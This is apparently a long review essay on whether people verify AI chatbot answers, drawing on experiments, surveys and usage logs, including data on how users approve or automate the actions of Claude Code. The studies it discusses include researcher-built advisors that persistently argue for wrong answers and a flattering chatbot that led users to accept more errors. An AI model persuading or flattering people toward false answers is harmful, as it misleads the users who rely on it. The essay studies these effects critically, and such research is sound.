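*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a chatbot that replies to every objection, which is harder to resist than a puzzle assistant that gives one short explanation. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an advisor that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

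In the first four discussions, the advisor was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the group. The fifth discussion showed how much participants still relied on the advisor. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion and others didn't.

In Experiment 1, people received this feedback. The last question was chosen because they were unsure of it, and an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, such an advisor persuaded 89%, almost the same as one that had always been right (90%). Experiment 3 used a last question that each participant had answered correctly and with great confidence. The consistently wrong chatbot persuaded 21% of people to abandon the right answer if they had received feedback, and 48% if they hadn't.

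Jones and colleagues combined the first three experiments, whose 671 participants were psychology students at a US university. In discussions where the advisor disagreed with the student, students one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were 3.9 percentage points less likely to end up with the advisor's answer, and their confidence moved 3.6 points less towards it.

Need for cognition was one of ten parts of a questionnaire on how easily people are persuaded, so the researchers corrected for the ten tests. The result for confidence remained significant (p = 0.009), while the result for being persuaded fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). No other part was significant after the correction for either outcome. The analysis was exploratory, and the need-for-cognition statements in this questionnaire mostly describe avoiding thought, for example by preferring tasks that require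 little of it.

As with the puzzles, this personality trait has a smaller effect than feedback that the AI had been wrong. Students one standard deviation above the average and one below it would differ by about eight points, while feedback in Experiment 3 lowered the share who gave in to the consistently wrong chatbot by 27 points.

Resisting an advisor is also different from catching its errors. The estimate combines advisors that argued for the right answer with advisors that argued for the wrong one. The researchers adjusted for whether the advisor was right but reported a single effect, so a student high in need for cognition may also have resisted some correct advice. If Lena resists right and wrong advice equally, she keeps some correct answers that Omar gives up, but also some mistakes that he would have let the chatbot fix.

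Jones and colleagues suggest that people low in need for cognition give in sooner because they may be less willing to work through a fluent, dense argument. This effort account fits the result well, but people who enjoy thinking may also have reasoned more carefully the first time and so had more to say in defence of their answer. The analysis adjusts for initial confidence, but confidence is a poor measure of how good someone's reasons are.

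Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic and probability gave more accurate answers at the start, but they weren't significantly harder to persuade. The researchers take this as a sign that willingness to think may matter more than expertise. Since they did not test expertise directly, they are comparing enjoying thought with feeling knowledgeable. Feeling knowledgeable had already seemed to offer little protection in the study of home energy use.

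Like the puzzle studies, these experiments did not observe whether people look things up. The researchers told participants not to use search engines or textbooks and excluded anyone who admitted to consulting an outside source, which removed 21 people from the first three experiments. This makes sense in a study of persuasion, but it excluded the only participants known to have consulted outside sources, as a careful user would at home.

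Participants asked the advisor probing questions, a weak kind of check, in about half of the conversations across the four experiments. The result for need for cognition concerns participants' outcomes, so it doesn't show whether those who enjoy thinking asked more of these questions.

### From resisting answers to checking them

Across six studies with 1,341 people, Lau and colleagues developed a 13-statement questionnaire on critical thinking in the use of AI. Five statements are about checking AI answers, such as looking at their sources before relying on them. Four are about wanting to understand how AI produces its answers, and four are about AI's wider effects, including those on the environment. In the last study, people with higher scores used verification strategies more often and used more kinds of them. They also judged more accurately whether claims were true in a fact-checking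 task with a GPT-powered chatbot.

This is evidence that a questionnaire can predict which people check more. It is weaker evidence that people who enjoy thinking check more, because a third of the total score comes from asking people whether they check. People who say they check do in fact check, which is reassuring about the questionnaire but doesn't explain why they check. The score also includes attitudes unrelated to verification, so someone who worries about data centres and is curious about how models work could score fairly high while rarely opening a source.

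The part on wanting to understand AI is the closest to need for cognition, but it covers only one subject. People with higher total scores were also more open to experience, a personality trait that includes intellectual curiosity. Both findings fit the idea that curious people check more. In the third study, 376 US adults also completed the 18-statement need-for-cognition scale and a scale of actively open-minded thinking. These comparisons are between questionnaires, so even a strong correlation would show only that people who say they enjoy thinking, or say they are open to contrary evidence, also say they check.

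Other researchers treat need for cognition as a control variable. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), an experiment on whether web search results help people detect hallucinations, measured it with six statements and controlled for it because it can affect how thoroughly people process information. This is a sensible precaution, but the researchers assumed the trait matters instead of testing whether it does.

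In the browser study by Yazan and colleagues, which recorded what people opened, those who knew more about chatbots did not verify more by any of the study's measures, but they gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers suggest that this knowledge helped people evaluate what they read, including the sources they opened. Need for cognition could work the same way. People with a higher need for cognition might open no more pages than others but still catch more errors, because they read those pages more closely.

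## Whether checking follows general trust or is a settled habit

In the rule, general trust in AI systems lowers p, the perceived chance of an error, for every question. People who trust AI more should therefore check a chatbot's answers less, whether they ask about tax or back pain, and a few survey questions about trust should be enough to predict who checks.

The rival view is that checking is a routine that people keep up even when they trust chatbots. Someone can proofread every email without doubting their spelling, and someone who learned at work to look everything up may go on doing so with a chatbot they think is excellent. If this is right, companies could increase trust in chatbots without making people check less.

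Both views can be partly true, because a habit of checking may have begun as distrust. But if checking follows general trust, more trusting people should check less, whereas if it is a settled habit, trust and checking should be largely unrelated. Two recent studies tested this and got opposite results.

### Six questions and a browser log

The best evidence that trust matters comes from the browser study by Yazan and colleagues. They paid 199 people to answer six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had already answered each question on the page. It was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. Some participants got a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis.

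Participants could write to the chatbot, press a button that opened Google's results for the question, or go anywhere else on the web. A browser extension recorded the address of each page they opened. The researchers sorted these pages into AI sources, such as other chatbots and Google's AI summaries, and everything else.

Most participants behaved the same way on all six questions. Eighty-two opened a non-AI page for every question, 63 for none, and 54 for some. About 55% opened one on any given question. If each person's chance had been 55% every time, only five or six people would have opened one for every question, and about two for none.

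Not all of the 63 accepted the chatbot's word. About eight consulted other AI sources, and roughly 29 more opened nothing but wrote to the chatbot. That leaves about 26 people, or 13% of the sample, who did nothing the software could record. They could still have checked from memory, though probably not often, since participants rated their familiarity with the topics at only about 2 out of 7.

Hardly anyone used the links in the chatbot's answers. Those links accounted for 1% of the non-AI pages people opened. Their design may be part of the reason. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, a 2026 comparison of nine chatbots and similar systems, concludes that current designs often treat references as decoration rather than something to interact with.

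After the six questions, participants rated four statements about trust, including "AI chatbots are reliable". The researchers then estimated how trust and other factors were related to the odds of opening a page. For participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher (1.15 points on the seven-point scale), the log-odds of opening a non-AI page were 2.72 lower (p < 0.001). These participants were also less likely to open another AI source (−1.18 in log-odds) but more likely to write to the chatbot in front of them (+0.99).

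Yazan and colleagues think trusting people were using the chatbot to verify its own answers. They may be right, but they counted messages without reporting what the messages contained, and people may also write to a chatbot because they are curious about a topic, such as man-eating tigers, the subject of another question.

Chatbot literacy did not significantly predict opening non-AI pages (0.58, p = 0.201). The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate link, and literacy was measured by participants' own ratings of how well they understood seven terms such as "token" and "hallucination".

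People also looked up right answers as often as wrong ones (0.02, p = 0.922), so they weren't checking because they could sense which answers were false. They opened more non-AI pages for questions they rated as hard for the chatbot (0.41, p = 0.007), but they gave this rating after answering, when some had already found out that the chatbot was wrong.

### How much of the difference lies between people

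The published figures allow two further calculations, which are arithmetic and not results that the researchers report.

Their model gives each participant a fixed tendency to open pages, and adds some chance variation on each question. After the model accounts for trust and the other predictors, these tendencies still have a variance of 28.5. The chance part of a logistic model has a variance of about 3.29 by definition. The share of the remaining variation that lies between people is therefore

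28.5 / (28.5 + 3.29) ≈ 0.90, or about 90%.

A variance of 28.5 means a standard deviation of about 5.3, which is very large on this scale. Under the model's baseline conditions, someone with a typical tendency to open non-AI pages had about a 61% chance of opening one. The chance was above 99% for someone one standard deviation higher and below 1% for someone one standard deviation lower.

The second calculation concerns the size of the trust effect. Taken at face value, −2.72 is an odds ratio of about 0.07, which would make trust a far stronger predictor than anything else in this reference. But the coefficient compares two people who share the same underlying tendency and differ only in trust. Most participants were so close to always or never opening a page that even a large push would hardly change what they did. A standard approximation gives the effect averaged over everyone:

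−2.72 / √(1 + 0.346 × 28.5) ≈ −0.83

The odds ratio is about 0.44, so if 55% of people with average trust open a page, about 35% of people one standard deviation more trusting do. This difference is still substantial and corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.4.

Trust nevertheless leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. On the model's scale, it contributes a variance of 2.72², or 7.4, compared with the remaining 28.5. That is about a fifth of the total, if we ignore the other predictors. Some of the people who trusted chatbots least must have looked up nothing, and some who trusted them most, everything.

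These figures are rough because the data have two peaks. When someone opens a page six times out of six, their real chance of opening one could be 95% or 99.99%. The model assumes that tendencies follow a bell curve, and the 28.5, unlike the counts of 82 and 63, depends heavily on that assumption.

### Opening pages and getting the answer right

The study also recorded whether people followed the chatbot and whether they found the right answer, so checking, disagreeing and catching errors can be analysed separately. The table gives odds ratios calculated from the published coefficients. They are per standard deviation, except in the row comparing the warm chatbot with the neutral one.

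| Predictor | Opening a non-AI page | Following the chatbot when it was wrong | Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust | 0.07 | 2.03 | 0.69 |
| Chatbot literacy | 1.79 (not significant) | 0.86 (not significant) | 1.51 |
| Confidence in one's answer | Not in the model | 0.75 | 1.46 |
| Familiarity with the topic | 0.75 (not significant) | 1.52 | 0.64 |
| Difficulty for the chatbot, as rated by the user | 1.51 | 0.15 | 2.48 |
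| Warm chatbot | 0.55 (not significant) | 2.05 | 0.75 (not significant) |
| Number of non-AI pages opened | Not applicable | 1.12 (not significant) | 1.08 (not significant) |

The ratios in the first column aren't comparable with those in the other columns. They look more dramatic mainly because people differed so much in whether they opened pages.

Trust is the only trait in the table linked to all three outcomes. Trusting people opened fewer pages. They also followed more wrong answers, as they did in the puzzle experiments, and got fewer of those questions right. But when the chatbot was right, they did better than others because they were less likely to reject a correct answer. These gains and losses cancelled out over all six questions, so trust had no significant effect on accuracy. With a chatbot that was right more than half the time, trusting people might well have been more accurate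 overall.

People who felt they knew the topic were more likely to follow a wrong answer, like Daniel after his few articles about tax. But familiarity ratings here were so low that the comparison is mostly between people who felt they knew nothing and people who felt they knew a little.

Confidence in one's answer went with accuracy, but as in the medical experiment, participants gave this rating after any checking they had done.

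Users of the warm chatbot followed wrong answers more often, although they didn't open significantly fewer pages. It matters to separate these outcomes because a researcher who measured only page visits would have missed the harm from warmth.

The last row shows that when the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more non-AI pages were no more likely to get the answer right. The result was the same when the researchers recorded only whether people had opened any such pages. One explanation is that people checked badly. Participants often wrote that they looked for agreement between sources, and Yazan and colleagues think many of them settled for a single page that agreed with the chatbot.

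However, the choice of questions made this likely. For each one, the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in the search results. On plant species, the chatbot answered Venezuela, when the correct answer was Colombia. A Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, so someone who checked there would have found support for the wrong answer. In the rule's terms, these questions had an unusually low d. Looking up a museum's opening hours or the dose of a common medicine should work better.

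People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate overall, and the researchers suggest using other AI tools to verify answers. Two findings weaken that advice. The benefit was clear when the chatbot was right but not when it was wrong (p = 0.329), so a second AI may mostly have reassured people about answers that were already correct. People also weren't more accurate on the questions where they used more AI sources than they usually did. The higher overall accuracy therefore seems to reflect differences between the people, and gives little reason to think the extra sources helped.

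### Trusting users who say they double-check

Aung Pyae's survey, reported in *Verification Without Distrust*, is the main evidence that checking is a settled habit. He recruited 153 people through online communities interested in technology. More than half were aged 18 to 24, 70% were students, and about three quarters were in computing or engineering. Two thirds used a chatbot every day.

Participants rated two statements on a five-point scale: "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it." About 37% agreed with the first and 67% with the second. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

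Pyae concludes that verification is routine work and compatible with trust. One participant usually trusted the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but added "i always check the response". Pyae describes trust as an attitude that changes slowly, and checking as something people do in the moment, out of habit and because the interface makes it easy.

Pyae says only that the survey found no detectable link between trust and checking, which doesn't prove that none exists. Five participants gave the same rating to all ten statements, probably without reading them. Someone who ticks 5 for everything appears to trust chatbots completely and to double-check them constantly, so a few such people can hide a negative correlation. When Pyae removed these five, the correlation changed from 0.01 to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04.

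That result is still not significant, and Pyae treats it as confirming the null hypothesis. But a survey would need about 540 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.12, and his had 148 after the screening. The survey is good evidence against a strong link among people like these, but it was too small to show whether there is a weak one.

The participants' comments also support the habit view less clearly than the numbers do. In 108 comments about when they trusted or doubted a chatbot, the most common reasons for doubt were mathematical errors and invented references. 68% of participants said they always verify facts, and 37% said they always verify creative ideas. People who check facts but not ideas may be following a habit, but that habit takes account of where chatbots go wrong.

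The other behaviours Pyae asked about were related to trust differently. People who trusted chatbots more were slightly more likely to ask for a better version of an answer and to tell the chatbot when it was wrong, with correlations of about 0.2. This suggests that correcting a chatbot need not be a sign of distrust, since someone who thinks a tool is useless is unlikely to spend time improving its answers. But the evidence is weak, because the correlations weren't significant when he used a rank-based method.

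### Other tests of trust and checking

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) provides a third test, a fact-checking experiment led by Greta Warren, who also led the survey of 1,000 AI users. The experiment gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system built on a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage showing how certain it was. Most participants also saw an explanation. Two documents the system had used were in closed boxes on the same page, which participants could click to open.

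Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research, and ticked what they had based the decision on. A questionnaire at the end measured how much they trusted the system. Those who trusted it more were less likely to say they had used the documents (r = −0.29) and more likely to follow its verdict (r = 0.43).

The paper also reports correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 between trust and following the verdict in the experiment's three groups. These are probably mislabeled correlations between trust and using the documents, because their average is −0.29, the overall figure for using the documents, while the overall figure for following the verdict is 0.43. If so, more trusting people reported using the documents less in every group, though the link wasn't significant in one of them.

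What people opened looks quite different from what they said they used. For every claim, 64% of participants opened both documents. Only three people never opened one, so nearly all the trusting participants checked at least once. The researchers don't report whether trust predicted opening documents.

The high rate of opening also shows how much c matters. The researchers contrast it with earlier studies that linked to sources on outside pages, where only 10% to 28% of people clicked. When checking takes one click and the task is about judging evidence, trusting people also check, though they may give less weight to what they find.

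The classroom study *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* used eye tracking to see whether students looked at sources. Students who trusted the tool more for the task made fewer attempts to compare sources (r = −0.38). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some students had only a chatbot while others could also search the web. The chatbot-only group trusted its tool most and could check only by asking the chatbot for a second source. Combining the groups would therefore produce a negative correlation even if trust had no effect on how much any student checked. The trust measure was also specific to the task, which makes it closer to confidence in the AI than to general trust.

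### Why the results differ

Yazan and colleagues' result corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.4, and Pyae's corresponds to one between −0.12 and zero. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

Pyae measured trust and checking with one statement each, and single ratings are noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero. If 60% of the variation in each rating reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance, a true correlation of −0.4 would appear as about −0.24. That is outside the range Pyae's full sample allows, but within the range once the five careless participants are excluded. Noise could therefore explain much of the gap, but only if those participants are excluded.

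His participants also reported their own checking, while the browser extension recorded it. People may say they double-check because it sounds responsible, and if trusting people exaggerate more, self-reports would hide a real difference in checking. Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, because the fact-checking experiment also relied on what people said they had used, and it found a link with trust.

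The studies also differ in what they count as checking, which seems more important. "I double-check it" can mean looking something up, thinking it over, or asking the chatbot again. In the browser study, trusting people wrote to the chatbot more and opened other pages less. A user who asks "Are you sure?" and is satisfied with the reply could honestly agree with Pyae's statement, but the browser log would show no other pages opened. Trust may change how people check more than whether they feel they have checked.

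The biggest problem for the claim that trust drives checking is that Yazan and colleagues measured what they call "prior trust" after the task, in which the chatbot had been wrong half the time. Only people who looked things up had much chance of noticing the errors. One participant explained their distrust by writing that chatbots "were mostly wrong", which sounds like a conclusion from the experiment.

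If about half the participants checked and half didn't, a correlation of −0.4 means that the two groups' average trust differed by about one point on the seven-point scale. Finding several errors in a row would have to lower trust by that full point to explain the whole link. That is a large drop, but not an absurd one, since reading a few cards about the risks of AI lowered trust by 0.4 points on a five-point scale in the health experiment described earlier.

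The fact-checking experiment has the same weakness, and its participants described trust affecting checking and checking affecting trust. One wrote "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Another said that a verdict that contradicted the documents made the AI seem less trustworthy. Pyae's survey avoids this problem because its participants had no task to react to, but years of checking could also have shaped their trust.

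Trust ratings in Pyae's sample were about as spread out, relative to the length of the scale, as those in the browser study. This weakens the case that the sample was too narrow for trust to predict checking. It may matter more that most participants were students. A student who could lose marks for an invented reference has a reason to check it however much they trust the chatbot. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, one participant gave a university essay as an example of when they verify. If most of Pyae's participants were thinking of coursework, a large L could have hidden differences in p.

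The browser study had an unusual sample too, though its participants were aged 19 to 78. Most people who started it left once they learned they had to install an extension. Those who stayed may have been less worried about privacy or more eager for the money. The dropout would exaggerate the link between trust and checking if, for example, people who distrust technology and rarely check anything were especially likely to leave, because the distrustful people who remained would then be mostly checkers. There is no sign that this happened, but it remains possible.

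Participants also knew that the extension was recording them, and there was a search button beside every question. Both probably encouraged checking. Some checking may have gone unrecorded, because the software let people delete addresses from the record and some may have used another browser window. The researchers also removed people who had agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, so the share who checked nothing was probably higher among all participants than among those who were kept.

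In the survey of knowledge workers, general trust did not predict critical thinking once confidence in the AI on the task was taken into account. But Yazan and colleagues accounted for something close to that confidence, by asking how hard each question was for the chatbot, and trust still predicted whether people opened pages. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the survey didn't measure checking separately, and a rating of one question's difficulty may capture only part of a worker's confidence in a tool.

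The evidence favours a modest negative link between general trust and looking things up outside the chat. Pyae's result makes a strong link unlikely among young technical users, and reverse causation has probably inflated the links in the other studies. None of those studies has shown that raising someone's general trust makes that person check less.

### A habit, or one decision made six times

Yazan and colleagues conclude that the decision to verify depends mainly on the user. Across six questions in one sitting, 82 people always opened a page and 63 never did. This consistency seems to support the habit view, whatever role trust plays, but a single sitting can't show a lasting trait.

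The participants spent about 20 minutes on six similar trivia questions, each worth an extra ten pence, so a person could decide on the first question how to handle them all and have no reason to change their mind. Suppose a search takes half a minute and catches half of the chatbot's errors, and a right answer is worth two minutes of effort. Under the rule, checking is worthwhile if p is above 0.5 / (0.5 × 2), or 50%. Nadia thinks the chatbot gets 40% of such questions wrong, so she never checks. Ben thinks it gets 60% wrong, so he checks all six times. They would appear at opposite extremes in the log, even though neither has a habit and their opinions of the chatbot aren't far apart.

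Participants might also have understood the task differently from one another. One may have thought the researchers wanted to see how well people work with a chatbot, and another that participants were expected to use the search button. Each would then behave consistently for the 20 minutes, but this would not show how they check at home.

After the task, the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot. Only 33 people wrote that they always check answers, so at least 49 of the 82 who had opened a page for every question didn't describe themselves that way. The largest group, 115 people, said it depended on things such as whether the answer sounded wrong. The researchers see these answers as matching the log, but the log has far more people at the extremes than the answers do.

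In the US survey of everyday use by Warren and colleagues, only about one in 20 people said they always or never verify, while 73% of participants in the browser study always or never opened a non-AI page. People may avoid words like "always" in a survey, and the two studies counted different things. Still, the simplest explanation for the gap is that everyday questions vary in ways that the browser study's six trivia questions don't. Someone who looks up every medical answer and no recipes would say "sometimes" in a survey, but could turn out to check always or never in an experiment about only one of these topics.

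The same survey gives the habit view some support, because people's reasons for checking often had little to do with distrust. The three most common were to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%), to be sure before passing them on (52.2%), and to test how accurate the AI was (39.8%). "I don't trust AI very much" was a listed reason but wasn't in the top three.

Some people describe a fixed routine. In the survey reported in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, respondents wrote that they always ask for links, or that they compare two or more AI tools. These people have unusually strong reasons to be careful, since a mistake could harm a child and their doctor may know little about the disease. They may check out of habit, or they may check because each question they ask is high-stakes.

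Other users say that both their trust and their checking depend on the question. The trainee science teachers interviewed for *Evidence, trust, and objectivity with generative AI* rarely spoke of trusting or distrusting AI in general. One trusted a chatbot more on photosynthesis, because the trainee could spot errors instantly, and verified only the key details. The trainees trusted it less and checked more on unfamiliar topics, and they were stricter about material for their pupils than about answers for themselves. But a few began with other sources whatever the topic and used the chatbot mainly to reword or organise what they had found.

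These interviews suggest that a person's checking can change with their trust, even if a general trust score is a poor guide to who checks most. To find out whether checking is a settled habit, researchers would have to measure people's trust before the first question and then observe them more than once, ideally weeks apart and with questions that differ in topic and importance. Someone who checks every answer in two trivia experiments months apart, but accepts a chatbot's advice about his boiler in between, has a habit of checking in experiments but not a general one.

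## Whether checking declines with longer use

If someone has a settled habit of checking, it should survive months of use. The usual worry is that people who start out careful with a chatbot grow careless as they get used to it.

New users don't know how accurate the model will be, so they check its answers. Most of the answers turn out to be right, which lowers the users' estimate of the chance of an error. Checking takes effort and usually finds nothing wrong, and skipping a check usually does no harm. After a few hundred good answers, users are used to not checking. Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that practice doesn't eliminate this sort of complacency in people who monitor older kinds of automation.

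On the other hand, experience may teach people where the tool fails. Someone who has handed in a reference the model invented is unlikely to forget it. Experienced users may then check less overall but keep the checks that matter, like Clara, who checked only her references. Users who believed everything at first may even come to check more.

But people can learn from experience only about the errors they discover. Suppose Ines and Jonas each ask a chatbot 50 questions in their first month, and it gets five wrong. Ines checks every answer, finds four of the five errors, and concludes that the chatbot is wrong 8% of the time. Jonas checks ten answers, one of which is wrong. Even if he finds that error, he will estimate an error rate of 2% if he assumes the 40 unchecked answers were right. Ines then has a reason to keep checking, while Jonas has a reason to check even less. Users discover some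 errors without checking, such as wrong opening hours when they arrive at a locked gate, but they may never discover an invented statistic in a report.

### Years, hours and repetitions

Which of two users counts as more experienced can depend on whether experience is measured by length or frequency of use. A person who has asked one question a month for four years has asked 48, while someone who started a month ago and asks 20 a day has asked about 600.

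If frequent users check less, it is hard to tell whether heavy use made them complacent or whether people who trusted chatbots from the start use them more. Length of use is also hard to interpret, because people who tried ChatGPT in its first weeks probably differ from those who waited three years.

Many experiments study repetition within one session, which differs from longer use. A participant who answers 30 questions in an hour may check less towards the end because they are tired, bored or sure they know what the researchers want. They rarely have time to suffer from an error they missed. Changes within a session can also fade quickly. In the event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, confidence in the AI rose, but the rise soon faded.

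### New and experienced users of a coding agent

With usage logs, researchers can compare beginners with experienced users on a larger scale than most surveys allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and AI agents. Many were in Claude Code, a program in which the company's language model edits files and runs commands on a user's computer.

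By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking. New users did this throughout about 20% of their sessions. The share was over 40% among experienced users, according to the summary of findings that CFA UK, a society for investment professionals, reposted.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve every step and so seldom need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and intervene when something goes wrong.

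On that reading, people change how they supervise the agent rather than becoming careless. But the figures also fit another explanation, that people who let the agent run unsupervised may have more reason to interrupt it because it has gone further in the wrong direction by the time they look.

Neither figure measures verification. Approving an action means giving the agent permission to do something, such as delete a file or run a test. In the logs, a user who approves every action without reading it would look more careful than one who lets the agent work alone for half an hour and then checks the result by reading each line of code.

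A later product post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives a reason to doubt that users scrutinize requests much before approving them. Users approved 97% of the requests, and Anthropic suggests that manual review can become a habit. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it was explaining why it had made automatic approval the default. The 97% also doesn't prove inattention, since a user who read every request carefully would approve the same share if 97% of them were harmless.

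Automatic approval could have risen for other reasons. Anthropic notes that some users, once they knew the product, may have changed the default simply because they preferred to work that way. That takes one decision about a setting rather than hundreds of decisions to trust an action. Oversight could also fall if experienced users take on harder projects, even if they supervise each kind of project as they always did. Among developers who used Anthropic's models through its public programming interface, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the model's actions on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones.

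The comparison also mixes length of use with frequency. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February 2026. The Decoder describes the higher rate of automatic approval at roughly 750 sessions, and a user who had reached that number by publication must have averaged about five sessions a day. These very heavy users had at most five months' experience, and someone who has used the program twice a week for two years might behave quite differently.

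### How checking can fall when nobody changes

Anyone who reaches 750 sessions has also kept using the tool, and people who check a lot may be more likely to quit. They find more errors, and checking uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

In a hypothetical group of 100 new chatbot users, 50 check 80% of its answers and 50 check 20%, so the average is 50%. Over the next year, 30 of the frequent checkers and 10 of the others stop using the chatbot.

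| | Users who check 80% | Users who check 20% | Average checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After a year | 20 | 40 | 40% |

Average checking has fallen by ten percentage points, although no one who stayed has changed how often they check. A survey comparing this year's beginners with the users who remain from last year would find the same gap, and readers could easily mistake it for complacency. If the people who quit are mostly those who checked nothing and got into trouble, drop-out will instead raise average checking, even though nobody has learned to check more.

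Following the same people solves this problem but leaves others, such as changes in what they ask about. Suppose Elif checks 90% of the facts she needs for work and 10% of the recipes. In her first month, half her questions are about work, so she checks 50% of the answers. A year later, she also plans her meals with the chatbot, and only a fifth of her questions are about work. She now checks 26% of the answers (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%), even though she is just as careful about each kind of question as before.

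Changes in the models over time are a further difficulty. If a group of people all start using a chatbot in January, then by December they have 11 more months of experience and may also be using a better model. The group's records alone aren't enough to separate the two effects. Comparing the group with people who start in December holds the model constant, but it brings back the problem that early and late starters differ.

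Even very large logs may cover only a short period of each person's use. A later Anthropic study included about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions per person. Such a sample can show a great deal about how people use the program but little about how a typical user changes over time.

### Three waves at a German university

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports all three waves of a pilot survey of students and staff at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany. The waves took place over about six months and had 21, 36 and 23 participants.

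The participants changed between waves. At least 15 of the 36 people in the second wave were new, since only 21 took part in the first. Students made up 43% of the first wave and about 61% of the other two. The researchers compare percentages across waves, so a change could come from people changing their minds or from different people answering.

Participants were asked how they tackle difficult or complex problems and whether they could check that solutions were correct. In the table, the shares for ChatGPT with and without an internet search are totals for several of the sequences that participants could choose from.

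| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI every day | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Average rating of AI's reliability (1 to 8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Say they can check solutions to simple problems | 100% | 94% | 86% |
| Say they can check solutions to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Say they can check solutions to complex problems | 65% | 73% | 59% |
| Use ChatGPT and an internet search | 14% | 31% | 52% |
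| Use ChatGPT without an internet search | 10% | 31% | 13% |

Hümmer and colleagues see a paradox in the final wave. Participants used AI most for difficult problems, but fewer felt able to check the solutions than in earlier waves.

The fall from 86% to 68% does not show that participants checked less, because the question was about their ability to check. They may have lost skills by leaving problems to ChatGPT, or they may have tried to check its work and learned how hard that is. The researchers did not test whether participants could check its answers. The samples were also small. The percentages represent about 18 of 21 people and then about 15 of 22, and a 95% confidence interval for the later figure runs from roughly 47% to 84%.

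The closest thing to a measure of checking rose between the first and third waves. In the first, three of the five people who chose a sequence that included ChatGPT also searched the internet, and in the third, 12 of 15 did. This would fit the view that people learn to bring in other sources. But nine of those 12 said they searched before they asked ChatGPT, so their search wasn't a check on its answer, though it may have given them something to compare the answer with. Only three said they searched afterward, up from none in the first wave.

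The share of participants who used AI for "checking of correctness" rose from 52% to 70%, a result that is also easy to misread. It measures the use of AI to check work, which may be the participant's own, and doesn't measure whether participants check the AI.

The same group, with its lead author's name spelled differently, also published a paper on the third wave alone. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025) compare the first two waves and describe increasingly sophisticated verification, which they take as a sign of learning through practice. But they also report that some participants got into the habit of verifying too little. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite the paper, though it doesn't give the number of participants in either group.

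The paper's most striking result also depends on a figure that differs between two of its tables. Among people who had asked ChatGPT about the hardest of four maths problems, 93.8% believed the answer was correct. One table gives the share of all participants who solved this problem as 47.8%, and another gives it as 13.0%. The researchers use the lower figure to report a gap of 80.8 percentage points between belief and performance. With the higher figure, which the later paper uses, the gap is 46 points.

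### Four weeks of discussing the news with a chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 adults in the US and UK for a four-week study and analysed the 67 who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, judged them again, and finally judged new items without help.

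After the last session, the researchers sorted participants into five groups according to how their answers had changed since the first.

| Researchers' name for the group | Participants | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Learners | 18 (27%) | From doubting the chatbot to trusting it and saying it had taught them something |
| Persistent Self-Reliant Learners | 15 (22%) | Relied on their own judgement throughout and used the chatbot to confirm it |
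| Dependency Developers | 14 (21%) | From active judgement to passive acceptance |
| Consistently Collaborative Learners | 12 (18%) | Welcomed the chatbot's help throughout |
| Growing Skeptics | 8 (12%) | From openness to doubt about what the chatbot had taught them |

The 14 Dependency Developers are the best evidence in this study that checking declines, but the basis for classifying them is weak. The researchers classified participants by their answers to two open questions, one about whether the AI had taught them to identify true and false information and the other about their thinking during the conversation. Neither question asked whether participants had checked anything. Two people coded the answers and discussed their disagreements.

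The groups also overlap. The researchers used participant 48's comments to illustrate the Dependency Developers and quoted nearly the same comments for the Growing Skeptics. By week 4, this participant felt they had been "fairly passive in this process" because the chatbot did the fact-checking. That remark can be read as a description of dependence or as a criticism of the chatbot, and the researchers used it as both. Participant 6 also appears in two groups.

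Some participants may have become more careful. One Progressive Learner complained at first that the chatbot hadn't cited its sources. Four weeks later, the same person said the chatbot had taught them to compare an article with many credible sources. If they did, they had come to check the news more while also trusting the chatbot more.

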